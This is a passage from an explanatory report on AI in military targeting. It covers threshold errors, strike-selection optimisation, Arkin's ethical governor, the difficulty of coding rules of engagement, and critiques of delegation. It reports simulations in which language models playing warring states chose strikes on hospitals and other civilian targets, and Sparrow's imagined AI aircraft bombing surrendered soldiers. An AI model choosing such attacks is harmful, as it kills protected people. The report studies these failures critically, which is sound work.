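Overall accuracy is the share of all 100,000 people whom the program sorts correctly, and it is higher with the strict threshold. The F1 score, another common measure, combines the share of fighters found with the share of people on the list who are fighters, and it is higher with the loose threshold. Neither score is enough to choose between the thresholds, because each weights the errors in its own way. Overall accuracy, for example, counts a missed fighter and a wrongly marked civilian as equally bad, and a program that marked nobody would still be 98 per cent accurate.

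Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one finds 600 more fighters but wrongly marks 882 more civilians, or about one and a half civilians for each extra fighter. That might be reasonable if a mark only leads an analyst to open a file. If marked people are bombed, choosing the loose threshold means accepting mistaken attacks on hundreds of civilians. The right threshold therefore depends on how the marks are used, and a force that reuses a surveillance list as a target list changes the consequences of each error even if the software stays the same.

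These errors also differ in law from collateral damage, because the civilians on the list would be the people attacked rather than bystanders. The first legal issue is therefore distinction. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but neither that rule nor the duty of feasible verification sets a percentage threshold. Wolf interprets "feasible" as a balance between the civilians a precaution would save and the military disadvantage it would cause. A stricter threshold saves civilians but lets more fighters escape, and Wolf argues that commanders must quantify both effects.

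The phrase "false positive rate" can mean the share of civilians the program marks, or the share of marked people who are civilians. Wolf uses it for both. With the loose threshold, the first figure is 1 per cent and the second is 35 per cent. A commander who hears "one per cent false positives" could easily believe that 99 of every 100 people on the list are fighters, when the real number is 65.

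The share of civilians on the list also grows as fighters become rarer. In a city with only 200 fighters among 100,000 people, the program, using the same loose threshold, would find 180 of them and wrongly mark 998 civilians. About 85 per cent of the people on the list would be civilians, although the program's error rates would be unchanged.

The US National Security Agency faced this problem when it searched phone records in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. Its slides from 2012, published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a program that learned from the phones of seven known couriers. At a setting that missed half the couriers, it raised false alarms for 0.18 per cent of other phones. The agency was scanning about 55 million phones, so this rate, which it called very low, would produce about 99,000 false matches, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize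 A Terrorist?* More training examples cut the rate to 0.008 per cent, which would still mean about 4,400 false matches.

Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers militants may travel and make calls much as a courier does. The NSA was encouraged that 21 of its 500 top-scoring phones were already under surveillance. That shows some agreement with analysts' earlier suspicions, but not that those suspicions were right. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* concluded that it probably was not. But a program that only supplies leads can still do harm if people later treat the leads as identifications.

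### Choosing among strikes

Once staff have a list of possible strikes, the simplest model for choosing among them gives each strike a value $v_i$ and an expected number of civilian deaths $d_i$. It then maximises

$$\sum_i x_i(v_i-\lambda d_i)$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the force carries out strike $i$ and 0 if it does not. The Greek letter $\lambda$ (lambda) is the price of one expected civilian death, measured in points of target value. It is the reciprocal of $k$ in the earlier formula for proportionality.

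Take four possible strikes. Without any caps, the model selects every strike whose score is above zero.

| Strike | Value | Expected deaths | Score, $\lambda=1$ | Score, $\lambda=2$ | Score, $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 8 | 4 | −4 | −20 |
| **Selected** | | | **A, B, C, D** | **A, B, C** | **A, C** |
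| **Total value** | | | **35** | **23** | **14** |
| **Total expected deaths** | | | **12** | **4** | **1** |

The targets and the estimates are the same in all three cases. Changing $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 cuts the expected deaths from 12 to 1 and the total value from 35 to 14. The algorithm cannot determine which $\lambda$ is right, only which set of strikes is best for any given $\lambda$.

Target values affect the selection just as much. At $\lambda = 2$, the model rejects D because its eight expected deaths subtract 16 points and its value is only 12. If an intelligence officer raised that value to 17, the model would select D, and someone who reviewed only the civilian-harm settings would miss the change. The model also values each strike separately and adds the results, so it would give the two bridges discussed earlier the wrong value unless the staff entered the pair as a single option.

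Dillenburger (2012), in *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes*, a US Air Force dissertation, uses the same kind of trade-off to choose where to aim a bomb. One version gives separate weights to target damage and damage to civilian objects, then subtracts the weighted civilian damage from the weighted target damage. Dillenburger acknowledges that the values given to civilian objects are typically subjective. Other versions set a limit instead. One minimises civilian risk among aiming points with at least a 90 per cent effect on the target, and another maximises the effect among aiming points with at most 10 per cent civilian risk. A limit avoids an explicit exchange rate between the two, but someone still has to choose the percentage.

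A force can also add limits to the strike-selection model. With $\lambda = 1$ and a cap of three expected deaths per strike, the model drops D and keeps A, B and C, for four expected deaths in total. But the cap does not limit the number of strikes. If the staff found 100 more strikes like B, the model would select them all and add 300 expected deaths, with no strike over the cap. The staff could also bring D back by splitting it into three attacks on parts of the same compound, each worth four points, with three, three and two expected deaths.

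A cap for the whole operation limits total expected deaths but, on its own, gives no weight to deaths below the cap. Suppose the cap is nine and $\lambda$ is zero. The model then selects A, C and D, worth 26 points with nine expected deaths. A, B and C would have been worth 23 points with four expected deaths, so the model accepts five more expected deaths for three more points. If $\lambda$ were 1, it would select A, B and C under the same cap. The law supports keeping a penalty for expected deaths, since the duty to take precautions also applies below a cap.

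Someone must also define the operation, because a cap that restarts every month allows up to twelve times as many deaths over a year. If the staff count estimated deaths against the cap rather than the deaths that investigators later find, consistently low estimates will let the force exceed it without noticing.

### How a sound optimiser goes wrong

An optimiser can perfectly solve the problem set in its software and still recommend bad attacks, because that problem may differ from the one its users face. A common reason for the difference is that organisations measure what they can count. Tech Brew reports that, according to a former Israeli chief of staff, one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day. Previously, about 50 were generated a year. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) found that an American general judged Maven's developers by how efficient they made targeting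 rather than by software milestones. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

That goal includes decisions to reject a target, so it is better than a count of strikes, but it still measures speed. If 20 people divided the decisions among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, while the ability to check them was eroding.

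In the threshold example, switching from the strict setting to the loose one lengthens the target list from 1,298 people to 2,780. The system's output, measured by target count, more than doubles, but about 60 per cent of the added people are civilians. A team rewarded for the length of the list would have an incentive to loosen the threshold, even if no one wanted to kill civilians.

Data also go out of date. If 15 people take shelter beside target C after the last drone flight, the model will still assign no expected deaths to a strike on C and will select it at any $\lambda$. Training data can go out of date too. According to Probasco, soldiers testing Maven noticed that changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. An enemy is harder to correct for than the weather because, as the ICRC warns, opposing forces deliberately behave in unpredictable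 and deceptive ways. If fighters learn that changing phones often attracts attention, they can keep their old ones, and the program will then find mainly civilians who change phones for other reasons.

Some errors affect many targets at once. Suppose a list has 1,000 names and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The number of wrong names will usually be close to 50. Now suppose there is instead a one-in-ten chance that a single fault, such as a mistranslated word, has made 500 names wrong. The expected number of errors is still 50, but the force now risks attacking hundreds of civilians before it discovers the fault. A limit based only on expected errors does not distinguish between the two lists. However, a shared fault can be easier to find and correct, because checking a random sample can reveal it and a single repair can fix the whole list.

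A fault can also pass from one program to the next. The ICRC gives the example of a map that puts a civilian building in the wrong place and so distorts all later planning for the area. In the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, similarly describes chains of algorithms whose flaws feed into one another.

Uncertainty about a target's identity is often lost between the classifier and the strike-selection program. Target A has a value of 10 and one expected death if the identification is right. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the building is a home with ten people inside. Its expected value falls to 8 and its expected deaths rise to 3, so at $\lambda = 4$ its score drops from 6 to −4. If the classifier passes on only the word "headquarters", the program will recommend an attack that it would have rejected given the probability.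 Passing on the probability is better engineering, but it does not settle whether a one-in-five doubt is legally acceptable. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may come to treat such probabilities as a substitute for legal assessment.

An optimiser can produce precise results from crude assumptions. Dillenburger compared four models of how a bomb's damage declines with distance. The simplest treats everything inside a circle as destroyed and everything outside it as safe. In a test scene with one target and 20 civilian objects, with the weapon's accuracy and lethal range held constant, this model predicted much more damage to the target and much less risk to the civilian objects than the other three. An optimiser using it could calculate the best aiming point to the nearest centimetre and still underestimate the danger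 to a nearby school.

Optimisation can make errors in the estimates worse. Suppose 100 possible strikes would each kill four civilians on average, but the staff's estimates vary at random from one to seven. A cap of two estimated deaths then allows only strikes whose danger the staff have underestimated. The estimates may be right on average across all 100 strikes and still be far too low for the ones that go ahead. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. A force can detect it only by comparing predicted deaths with actual ones.

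### Where optimisation reduces harm

Some choices do not require anyone to price a life. Suppose staff have four ways to attack the headquarters:

- a large bomb by day, with a 95 per cent chance of success and 50 expected civilian casualties
- the same bomb at night, with a 95 per cent chance and 12 casualties
- a smaller bomb from the east at night, with a 90 per cent chance and six casualties
- the smaller bomb from the north at night, with a 90 per cent chance and two casualties

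A program can discard the daytime attack and the approach from the east, because each has an alternative that works equally well and hurts fewer people. Everyone who cares at all about civilians should agree, whatever their $\lambda$. Choosing between the remaining options, a 95 per cent chance of success with 12 casualties and a 90 per cent chance with two, requires a judgement. Engineers call the set of options left after such a search the Pareto front. A staff comparing thousands of combinations could easily miss the least harmful ones.

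The law sometimes requires nearly this kind of search. Under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who can gain a similar advantage from any of several military objectives must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. People still have to decide which advantages are similar before searching for the objective that minimises this danger.

Dillenburger's aiming method shows how much a small adjustment can matter. If a school stands just east of a target, moving the aiming point ten metres west may spare the school and still destroy the target. American procedure allows this only at the later levels of the collateral damage estimate, and Dillenburger suggests there is a case for considering it at every level. Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel (2016), in *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage*, account for civilian harm directly when assigning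 weapons to targets. Their algorithm meets a required level of damage to each target while minimising both excess force and collateral damage. In their computations, the reduction in collateral damage decisively outweighed the loss from using somewhat more force than necessary.

AI might also help before anyone chooses a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* argues that it could make target vetting faster and more accurate. Staff could use the time saved to check doubtful identifications or to prepare more strikes. If better planning cut expected civilian deaths per strike from four to two, but faster staff work raised the number of strikes from 10 to 30, total expected civilian deaths would rise from 40 to 60.

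There is little evidence from actual operations. Shabibi examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017, and found no evidence that the algorithms had reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that used them is still classified, so outsiders cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in the campaign.

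## Can the laws of war and rules of engagement be programmed?

A cap on expected deaths is easy to program because it is already a number. Most IHL and ROE are written in words, and a weapon that selects its own targets can follow them only if someone turns them into conditions that a computer can check. The best-known attempt is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed between 2007 and 2009. Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and, according to Communications of the ACM, received a three-year grant of $300,000. Many military ethicists dispute his hypothesis that machines might eventually behave more humanely in war than soldiers.

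### The ethical governor

The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a prototype that they tested on a simulated drone. In these tests, the drone's other software proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified, and the governor had to block the unlawful ones. It works in five steps:

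1. It turns data from sensors, maps and the mission plan into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks whether the identification is certain enough. If not, the robot can move to get a better view.
3. It checks a list of prohibitions, which come from IHL and the ROE. If any of them applies, the robot may not fire.
4. It checks a list of obligations, which come from the ROE, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one must apply.
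5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm, and blocks the attack if even the best option would do too much.

In symbols, the weapon may fire only if

$$D \land \lnot(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m) \land (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n) \land P$$

where $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". $D$ is true if the identification is certain enough, each $F$ is a prohibition, each $O$ is an obligation, and $P$ is true if the search finds an option with acceptable harm.

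A robot with no obligations on its list can never fire. Arkin wanted this restriction so that every shot would trace back to an instruction for which someone had accepted responsibility. But ROE often permit an attack without requiring it. Under the American rules described earlier, troops *may* attack members of a declared hostile force on sight, so a pilot is free to hold fire. A programmer has to change "may" to "must" before the governor can act on that rule.

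Programmers can change a prohibition in the same way. In one test, loosely based on a real case from 2006, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral inside its kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the designers had classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks and the target was near one. The legal rule behind this check prohibits attacks on cultural property, but the programmed version prohibits attacks on anything near it, with no exception for an enemy who fights from the site. Someone also had to choose the distance that counts as near. The programmed rule errs on the side of caution, but an enemy who learned of it could protect artillery by placing it beside a museum.

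The last step, the search, starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. The program discards points that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimated harm. If that harm is too high relative to the target's importance, the program moves to a less effective weapon, until none is left. In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The program found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

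The program accepted that risk because of a table that its designers had filled in with made-up values:

| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The table uses broad categories to set how much civilian harm is acceptable for a given level of military advantage. "High" is its top category, so it sets no upper limit on harm for the most important targets. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, concluded that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality. Arkin's prototype fits that conclusion because it only looks up a judgement its designers made beforehand.

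In their tests, Arkin and his colleagues also assumed that a robot could tell fighters from civilians and reliably measure how certain it was. They acknowledged that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. Their simulations therefore show only that the logic gives the intended answer when its inputs are true. If the robot mistakes a wedding for a group of fighters, the governor will apply its rules correctly to false information.

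### Before and after the attack

Arkin's team added two components around the governor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the responsibility advisor, which is used before the mission. The operator logs in with a name, a military identity number and the date of their last training, and picks a mission that a commander has approved. The program then displays every obligation to use force, one at a time, with real cases that illustrate the ethical issues, and the operator has to accept each obligation. It next shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

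In a feasibility test, one of the experimenters played a new user in two scenarios, and the advisor program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Later experiments would have to test whether it made people more likely to obey the law. A signature shows who accepted a rule, but an operator can click through 30 obligations without thinking about any of them.

The advisor also handles overrides. One person can immediately stop the robot from firing. Making it fire after the governor has refused requires two people, who must first read an explanation of each rule they are about to break. The system also immediately notifies military lawyers and international authorities. The designers suggest it may be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system can err only by not firing.

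The published logic for the override shows how easily a safety feature can go wrong in code. The override reverses the governor's decision, whether that is to permit or refuse an attack. Suppose an operator switches it on to stop an approved attack, and the target then drives up to a hospital. The governor withdraws its permission, and the override, still on, turns that refusal into permission to fire. The two-person rule should prevent this if the programmers apply it every time the governor's decision changes. A separate stop signal that always takes priority would be safer. Nallur similarly warns that a small typing error could reverse another robot's order of priorities.

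The second component, the ethical adaptor, works after an attack. It compares the harm that the governor predicted with the harm that occurred. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds points to a running total. The designers call this total "guilt", though they do not claim that the robot feels anything. As the total rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive.

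In a worked example, a robotic helicopter drops a guided bomb after predicting no harm to civilians. Troops nearby then report two dead civilians, and the robot detects damage to a building. The calculation is

$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75$$

Each civilian death adds 1 point. The adaptor adds 50 more because the deaths exceeded what the target justified, and 25 because the damage to the building did too. The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. The total is enough to disable the bombs, so the helicopter attacks its next target with missiles. That attack also kills more civilians than predicted. The total reaches its maximum of 100, and every weapon stays off until someone reviews the mission or overrides the adaptor.

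This automates the comparison between predicted and actual deaths that Garlasco said the American military never makes. It depends on somebody finding the dead. It also responds more to unexpected harm than to total harm, so if a strike kills 50 civilians as predicted, the comparison adds nothing. The helicopter's first strike, which killed two people and damaged a building, would have added 77 points on a mission of low importance but only 38.5 on one of high importance, because the designers halved the factor for important missions. They describe all these values as arbitrary placeholders, so any force that used the adaptor would have to replace them with values it was willing to defend.

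### Weapons that can only refuse

A less ambitious idea is to leave the decision to attack with whoever makes it now, but design weapons to avoid a few clearly unlawful targets. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call this "minimally-just autonomy". The weapons would use AI to avoid attacking protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites and people who signal surrender. They prefer this to the "maximally just" designs that others have proposed, and Galliott argues that fear of speculative AI has held back improvements to existing weapons.

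Arkin's governor has to determine correctly when an attack is lawful, which requires judgements about military importance and acceptable harm. A refusal-only weapon doesn't need to make those judgements because it never authorises an attack. Suppose a force launches 1,000 attacks, 20 of which would hit marked hospitals by mistake. A program that recognises 80 per cent of the markings, and wrongly reports a marking in 1 per cent of other attacks, would save 16 hospitals and cancel about ten legitimate attacks. It would miss the other four hospitals, which would also have been hit without the program.

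That argument holds only if staff stay as careful as before. If they came to rely on the program and aimed at 100 hospitals by mistake, they would still hit 20, and the program would have saved none on balance. The benefit also depends on markings that sensors can see. Many protective emblems are flags or paint meant to be seen by people at close range, and a long-range missile may not be able to tell apart two similar lorries when only one carries a red cross. An enemy can also paint false crosses on its lorries, and a real hospital can lose its protection if fighters shoot from it, so the weapon would sometimes fail to strike a lawful target.

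A refusal-only weapon would not protect the many people who are covered by the law but carry no marking, such as a family in an unmarked house. That is a reason to keep other safeguards, not to reject this one. It requires settling fewer disputed questions than any other proposal for programming international humanitarian law.

### One rule, word by word

Most ROE mix words that a program can check with words that it cannot. Take an invented rule for troops who are guarding a convoy:

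*Between 06.00 and 18.00, inside Area Delta, forces may attack a vehicle that shows hostile intent towards the convoy, after taking all feasible steps to check that it carries no civilians. They may not fire within 300 metres of a marked hospital.*

| Words in the rule | What a program can check | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "Between 06.00 and 18.00" | The clock | The time zone |
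| "inside Area Delta" | The vehicle's position on a map | What to do when the position is too uncertain to tell |
| "a vehicle" | The label from an image classifier | How certain the label must be, and whether a donkey cart counts |
| "within 300 metres of a marked hospital" | The distance to the nearest hospital on a list | Whether to measure from the gun or the point of impact, and who updates the list |
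| "carries no civilians" | Sometimes a camera image | How to treat passengers whom nobody can see |
| "hostile intent" | Speed, direction and response to warnings | Whether these signs amount to intent |
| "all feasible steps" | Which checks are available and how long they take | How much risk to accept for one more check |
| "may" | Whether the other conditions hold | Whether to attack |

Rules about time and place convert best into code. In a paper published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin describes work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on underwater vehicles that check their missions for breaches of such rules and stay out of forbidden areas while searching.

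"Hostile intent" is much harder to program because it depends on what the driver is thinking. Engineers could program a substitute, such as counting a vehicle as hostile if it is closer than 200 metres, approaches faster than 60 kilometres an hour and ignores a warning light. But a man rushing an injured child to hospital may meet all three conditions, while a bomber who drives slowly and waves to the guards meets only one. Soldiers make both kinds of mistake, and a well-tested substitute might make fewer. It would still be a different rule from the one the commander wrote, and someone would have to defend killing a driver solely because the vehicle met those three conditions.

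A program can work out part of what is "feasible" by comparing times. A car 200 metres away and moving at 72 kilometres an hour will arrive in ten seconds, too soon for a drone that needs 30 seconds to look through its windows. The same drone could easily inspect a van that has been parked for an hour. The guards could gain time to check the car by pulling back, which might expose the convoy, or by borrowing a drone from a patrol that needs it. But the rule does not specify how much danger they should accept, or impose on others, to be surer about the people in the car.

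Rules can also conflict. If gunmen open fire from a car beside the hospital, the 300-metre rule stops the guards from shooting back, although American ROE always allow a unit to defend itself. The programmer has to add an exception and decide whether it covers one rifle shot, or a gunman who has started to run away. According to Nallur, researchers who built early governors in formal logic found that even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee how the system would behave. Nallur also points out that designers have to choose the rules in advance, so a system that relies on them will struggle in situations nobody foresaw.

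When a rule uses a term that is hard to program, a person could decide whether the term applies. An officer could enter "hostile intent, white car, 14.02", and the program could check that the officer had the authority, that the entry was recent and that the car was inside Area Delta. This limits the program to checks it can do reliably, but the weapon has to wait for the officer, which removes much of the reason for making it autonomous.

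Recent work on machine-readable law is mostly about authority and record-keeping. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose in *Law at the Speed of AI* that every AI system, including an autonomous weapon, should be registered to a person or organisation that the law can hold responsible. The system would also carry a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can evaluate each time the system acts. A clause in that document could incorporate the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. The proposal extends to military mission plans.

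Such an instrument would improve on Arkin's advisor, which relies on operators to learn about changed prohibitions at their next login. If a commander narrowed Area Delta at noon, the new boundary could apply to an attack at 12:01. Investigators could establish which version of the ROE was in force and who had issued it. The instrument would not settle what "hostile intent" means. Its design allows for both clauses with fixed tests and clauses that software has to interpret, and Blycha and colleagues list drafting and military use among its limits.

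### Schieman's three difficulties

Arkin has always considered the translation difficult. In the UNODA paper, he notes that ethical rules are usually abstract, have conditions that are open to interpretation, can call for vague actions and often conflict. In 2017, he expected ethical software to be a decade or two away from use in battle. Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy goes further in *LAWS and the Law* (2024), arguing that people underestimate how hard it is to follow the law because they are so good at it themselves.

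The law contains different kinds of rules. Some are commands as exact as a line of code, like "if the dishwasher is empty, put your plate in it." Others grant permission, like the chess rule that allows a player to castle but does not require it. Others are general and determine countless more specific rules. The duty of precaution, for example, covers everything from the choice of fuze to the timing of a warning, while the ban on attacking marked medical vehicles is fairly concrete. People move between these kinds of rule without noticing, but Arkin's governor can represent only prohibitions and obligations, which is why the word "may" caused trouble.

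Words also vary in meaning. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule could be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing. Schieman cites research which found that people judge reasonableness by social norms, so the word's meaning may differ between communities. Longer definitions do not necessarily help. When Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he probably means never to do so unless someone is physically harming him. Telling the boy not to hit people "unless strictly necessary" would only add another phrase that needs interpretation.

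Finally, most rules cannot be applied in isolation. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibit killing an enemy "treacherously". Lawyers generally understand this as a ban on assassination in wartime, and the US Army's 1956 manual adopts that reading, but someone who read only the original sentence might not guess it.

Schieman's best example concerns ambulances. The First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. In wars against insurgents, ROE have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. No single rule determines how to weigh the Convention's purpose of helping the wounded against that military concern. A refusal-only weapon would let such an attack go ahead.

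Schieman does not claim that these problems are insoluble, since human brains solve them. He also has some sympathy for the view that a machine need not *follow* the law if its actions *comply* with it, so that engineers could train a program on examples of lawful attacks and judge it by results. But he objects that such a program would not learn that attacking civilians is always illegal. It would at best learn an approximation of that rule, and nobody could inspect the program to find out where the two differ.

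Testing can reduce this worry but not remove it. If a program passes 3,000 independent tests without making an unlawful choice, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. Over 100,000 decisions, that rate would still allow up to 100 unlawful ones. The estimate also holds only if the tests resemble the war, and the enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions that the tests did not cover.

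### Can language models read the rules?

Large language models change the problem because a user can give them a rule in ordinary words, whereas Schieman's imagined program could learn only from examples. A language model can take the ROE, the treaty, the army's legal manual and a file of past cases as input and generate an explanation of how they fit together.

In 2014, David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission on drones which concluded that no one could program autonomous weapons for ground combat in line with the Geneva Conventions. He has since changed his mind. In *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas), adapted from a June 2026 talk, he writes that it should now be possible to train an AI to act ethically. It would weigh the military effect of an attack against the expected civilian casualties, the confidence in the intelligence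 and the time available, "according to weights that human commanders have assigned". The system would log these weights so that others could examine and challenge them.

Language models remove much of the first difficulty because they handle commands, permissions and broad principles in the same document, without a programmer having to recode permissions as commands. They also help a great deal with the third, because they can compare many rules and cases at once. Schieman's complaint that trained systems fail outside familiar tasks quickly became outdated, as current models handle many tasks they weren't specifically trained to do.

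A model can give a sensible reading of "reasonable precautions", but shifting meanings are still a problem because lawyers and commanders may disagree with that reading or with each other. Someone with authority has to choose the reading that a force will use. A model also cannot determine from a rule's wording whether there are children in a car.

Omand's proposal has another gap. The strike-selection formula in the previous section contains a number, $\lambda$, that a commander can set and an auditor can read. A language model has billions of internal parameters, none of which is identified as the weight on civilian harm. A commander can still write a weight into the model's instructions or have another program apply one to the model's estimates. If the model does the weighing, only tests can show whether its choices match that weight.

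### Testing what models choose

Drinkall's simulations, mentioned earlier for their casualty index, tested choices of this kind. Each of the 90 simulations put six fictional countries into an air war lasting 14 turns. One language model played all six countries, and a separate prompt was used to summarise events after every turn. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 were each used in 30 simulations, with 10 set in the South China Sea, 10 in Eastern Europe and 10 in the Middle East.

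On each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions. Fifteen were diplomacy, cyber operations and other measures short of a strike. The other 15 were strikes on five military targets, five "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian targets (an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential area). Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a fixed casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

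| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty figure per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty figure per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

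The casualty figures cover only strikes on dual-use and civilian targets. Each target's figure was fixed, so the averages rose because the models chose targets with higher figures as the war went on.

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other models to strike a civilian target at least once. The number of such strikes differed significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models did not differ significantly in their strikes on dual-use targets. The setting had little effect on strikes against civilian targets but affected some other kinds of strike. Gemini-2.5 struck dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, although only the region's name had changed.

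If every country used all its actions, a simulation would contain 252 actions, and a model that chose at random would strike about 42 civilian targets. Even LLaMA-3.1 struck fewer than four. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, but the ban on attacking civilians does not allow occasional breaches.

Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and that the simulations left out the uncertainty and chance events of real wars. The study also had no human comparison, so its results cannot show whether officers would have done better. All three models have since been superseded, and their scores do not describe their successors, but a force could still rerun the method on any model it was considering buying. The ASIMOV programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to develop measures of how ethically difficult a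 military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it.

The form of the test also matters. Drinkall contrasts the simulations with work by Mavi and colleagues (2025), who gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and counted how often they refused. A model might refuse every such order but still choose an unlawful strike, unprompted, on the twelfth turn of a simulated war because it looks like a way to win.

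None of the strikes on civilian targets resulted from a vague rule or a blurred image, and the menu clearly labelled the hospital. A governor with a list of five forbidden targets would have blocked all of these strikes, using a few lines of code that anyone could inspect. This makes a good case for putting simple prohibitions around a language model, even one that can explain the law fluently. In a real war, however, a person or system would first have to recognise the hospital. The same list would also have allowed all of the dual-use strikes, about 15 to 17 in each simulation, and it cannot be used to decide whether a railway station is worth 30 civilian casualties.

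## Why do military ethicists object to delegating these choices?

Many military ethicists would object to letting a machine choose targets even if it chose well. Adding prohibitions to its program or testing it more thoroughly may improve its choices, but would not resolve this objection. Others think it would be wrong to refuse a machine that chose well, and anyone who objects has to answer their arguments.

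### The case for delegation

Arkin argues that machines could come to follow the law better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. Soldiers commit crimes, he says, because they are frightened, angry, exhausted or out for revenge. A machine is none of these things, and engineers can build the law into it. An uncrewed machine can also wait for a better look when a soldier would have to shoot first to stay alive.

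Human targeting could be much better. Close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan came from people misidentifying the target, according to work by Larry Lewis cited in Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023).

Deptula, a retired general, points out in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that the American directive already holds users of autonomous weapons to the law of war and the ROE, and assigns duties throughout the Department of Defense. He also describes commanding the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi troops had placed air-defence weapons beside protected sites, so he ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive. The bombs destroyed the weapons where explosive ones would have been unlawful. Deptula expects automation to make such precision more common.

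The example shows that accuracy can help a commander who wants to spare people nearby. Neither it nor most of the in-service weapons Deptula lists, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, show that a machine can tell a fighter from a civilian. Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because by definition they select targets, but a weapon can select the wrong ones. Arkin's claim is more careful because it is conditional. If machines did comply better, the lives saved would be a strong reason to use them.

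Commanders can fulfil their duty under the directive only if they can foresee roughly what the weapon will do. The best-known objection starts with a weapon whose behaviour its commander cannot foresee.

### Who answers for the deaths?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has given a confusing order. The system may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers who should face it here, and argues as follows:

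1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because they designed the system to learn and to make choices they could not predict. They may also have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people.
3. The commander cannot, because orders influence the system without determining what it does.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and nobody can make a machine suffer in the relevant way.
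5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. If there were no one to prosecute, the laws of war would also lose much of their force.

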